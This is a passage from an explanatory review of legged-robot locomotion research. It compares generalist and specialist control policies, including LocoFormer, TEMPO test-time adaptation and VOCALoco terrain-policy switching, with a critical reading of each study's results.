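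They also tested knees with a smaller range of movement than any in training. With a tenth of the normal range, the average reward was 16 for humanoids and 45 for quadrupeds. With a thousandth, which practically locks the knee, the averages were 4 and 26. Rewards were lower with a fifth of the normal range than with a tenth, even though a fifth was within the training range. These scores came from different sets of robots, which may not have been equally difficult.

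The distilled policy also controlled a real Go2 and, less successfully, a real H1, without training on either. However, the reported experiments focus on unseen bodies and do not show how much worse the policy performed on the training bodies than the specialists it copied.

### LocoFormer

A policy that depends on a description of the robot's body can fail if the description is wrong or the robot is damaged. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) therefore trained a policy that has to infer which body it controls. They generated 100,000 robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and widely varied their masses, motor responses and joint limits. The policy outputs commands for a long list of possible joints, and each robot uses only the commands for the joints it has.

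Training resembles RL², but the training program draws a new practice time for each trial, between zero and some maximum. During this time the robot can fall and restart as often as necessary, and then it has one final episode. The policy's memory persists after each fall, and rewards count from the start of the trial. (The paper uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) As in MetaLoco, the policy receives states and actions as input, but not rewards.

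At 50 commands a second, five seconds of walking already produce 250 steps of history. To limit the cost of attention, LocoFormer uses Transformer-XL, which divides the history into segments. Each layer attends to the current segment and to the previous layer's stored outputs for the segment before it. Those outputs already contain information from earlier segments, so every additional layer lets the network reach one segment further back. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, the longest possible memory is

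$$(6+1) \times 128 = 896 \text{ steps}$$

or about 18 seconds. To save computation, training doesn't send gradients back into the stored segments, so it can't directly teach the network what to store for later.

#### The comparison with specialists

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training set, with 1,000 environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot moved towards a random goal. They compared LocoFormer with a specialist for each robot, a recurrent policy trained the same way as LocoFormer, and a Transformer that received the robot's geometry but remembered only 64 steps.

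| Robot | LocoFormer, immediately | LocoFormer, after 5 seconds | Geometry given, short memory | Recurrent policy | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, humanoid | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| TRON1, biped without ankles | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| A1, quadruped | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Go2-W, quadruped with wheels | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Average of all ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

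On average, LocoFormer was 3 percentage points behind the specialists at first and 1 point behind after five seconds of practice. The largest initial gap was 13 points on TRON1, which tends to fall before the policy has learned to balance it. Practice reduced that gap to 4 points.

These small gaps may hide larger differences in the quality of walking. Many of the scores are already close to the maximum, and a robot that reaches the goal with a clumsy, inefficient gait can score as well as one that walks efficiently. Each specialist was also limited to one body but still had to handle many tasks in the formal sense, because the tests used rough ground and widely varied physical conditions. A specialist for one robot on one kind of floor might do better.

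The policy with geometry scored much lower on average than LocoFormer, despite having information that LocoFormer lacked. This is probably due to its short memory, since it still had to infer mass, friction and motor strength from about 1.3 seconds of movement. The recurrent policy did especially badly on bipeds. MetaLoco had succeeded with a recurrent memory of only 16 numbers, but all its robots were quadrupeds that learned from similar reference motions.

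#### Adapting beyond the training range

The researchers then doubled the training ranges of the randomized conditions and measured how long generated robots stayed upright in six-second runs on rough ground. Robots of all four types survived longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand. The improvement continued over several seconds of adaptation, whereas earlier locomotion policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history. With 50,000 episodes per setting, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But staying upright is easier than walking well, and this test did not include a comparison with specialists.

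LocoFormer also adapted to faults on real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a Go2, the robot tipped forward at first, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds. A Go2-W switched from rolling to walking when they disabled its wheels, and started rolling again when the wheels worked again. After they removed the lower legs of one robot, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked stably on the third.

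Of these faults, only the changes in mass closely matched the training robots, so these tests are stronger evidence of adaptation than DKitty's choice among familiar variants. But the paper describes individual demonstrations and gives no success rates.

Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training one specialist, so it saves computation only for someone who would otherwise train more than 500 specialists. Averaged over 100,000 generated robots, that is very little computation per robot, but nobody needs to control all of them. A better reason to train LocoFormer is that it can handle a body that changes during use, since an engineer can't prepare a specialist for every possible kind of damage.

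### Faults and payloads without a larger set of robots

Memory augmentation, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2025, prepares a legged robot for unfamiliar conditions without additional simulation. It transforms experience from the training tasks into plausible experience from other tasks, then trains a policy with memory on the result. For example, because a quadruped is symmetric, mirroring a recording of a robot with a weak left front leg produces a recording of one with a weak right front leg. The policy generalised to unseen tasks in simulation and on a real robot. However, the method depends on knowing a suitable transformation, and mirroring can't create experience of a kind of fault that is absent from the training tasks.

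Another option is to keep updating the weights on the robot. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, do this without rewards, which are often hard to measure outside a simulator. Their method, TEMPO, uses the critic from the original training as a substitute. It stores recent observations, favouring those where the critic expects a low return, and after every 128 steps it makes one update to reduce the loss

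$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\,Q\big(o_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big) + \lambda\, H\big(Z(o_i, \pi_\theta(o_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here $o_1, \dots, o_B$ are stored observations, $Q$ is the critic's estimated return and $Z$ is the critic's probability distribution over possible returns. $H$ is the entropy of that distribution, which is higher when the critic is less certain. Including the entropy discourages the policy from relying on actions for which the critic is overconfident, without changing the critic.

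Reusing an old critic is less risky here than when fine-tuning for new rewards, because the robot still has to follow the same commands and only the dynamics have changed. The critic's estimates may be too high for a robot carrying a load, but they can still indicate which actions tend to keep a robot upright and moving.

In eight simulated combinations of an extra load with slippery or rocky ground, TEMPO raised the average reward from 11.2 to 14.1. On a real Go2 with weights on two of its legs, four minutes of adaptation raised a score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. TEMPO also improved an RMA policy in simulation, even though RMA already estimated the conditions from recent motion.

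The policies in the main experiments trained on flat ground without domain randomization, which left a lot of room for improvement. Randomizing loads and terrain during training might have prevented some of the loss. The experiments also did not include a specialist trained with the weights attached, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap TEMPO closed.

### Terrain

Angarola and colleagues' policy for five terrains nearly matched a specialist policy on flat ground but fell far behind a specialist on a slippery floor. This suggests that different terrains can be harder to combine in one policy than different bodies, although the studies scored performance differently.

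Wu, Danesh and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALoco*, kept the specialists separate. They trained one policy mainly for walking on flat ground, one for climbing stairs and one for descending them, and built a system to switch between them on an ANYmal D quadruped. The robot's cameras provide a map of ground heights from one metre behind the robot to two metres ahead. For each policy, one small network estimates the chance that it can cross the next 1.5 metres safely, and another estimates its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance:

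$$c = \frac{\text{energy used}}{m g d}$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $d$ is the distance. The system rejects any policy whose estimated chance of success is below 92.5% (95% for the flat-ground policy) and chooses the one with the lowest energy cost from the rest. It switches only after making the same choice ten times in a row, which takes a fifth of a second. If no policy seems safe, the robot stops.

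The researchers compared this switching system with one general policy trained for rough terrain, using 100 simulated runs at each step height. On 22.5-centimetre steps, the specialists either crashed less often or reached the target every time, depending on the direction. On higher steps, the general policy got stuck or crashed, while the switching system often stopped in time. Stopping is useful, but engineers could add it to a general policy too. The comparison also doesn't hold total training equal, so the three specialists may have benefited from more training.

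Separate policies help because stairs and flat ground require different movements. On low steps, the flat-ground policy used less energy than the stair policies because it lifts the feet less. When descending, the climbing policy crashed in more than 10% of runs at every step height. But the robot can detect the terrain ahead from its height map, so a single network could in principle learn all three behaviours and switch between them. The specialists' lead on stairs probably reflects the difficulty of training such a network, so it may not be permanent.

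Keeping the policies separate also prevents new skills from damaging old ones. Wu and colleagues later added policies for climbing a wall and crossing a half-metre gap without retraining the existing ones. In *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), Rudin and colleagues instead distilled several terrain experts into one policy and then fine-tuned it with RL, which can correct some of the errors that distillation introduces.

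One policy can control legged robots with moderate differences in limb length, mass and motor strength with little loss in performance, if it was trained on similar bodies and has enough memory or a reliable description of the robot. These differences show up within a few steps and usually require an adjusted gait rather than a new skill. Specialist policies still perform clearly better on very slippery floors and high stairs, and they remain the safer choice for humanoids that differ from those in the training set. Variation in body and terrain may also be harder to handle together. Ai and colleagues used only flat ground for their thousand bodies, and the terrain studies each used a single robot.
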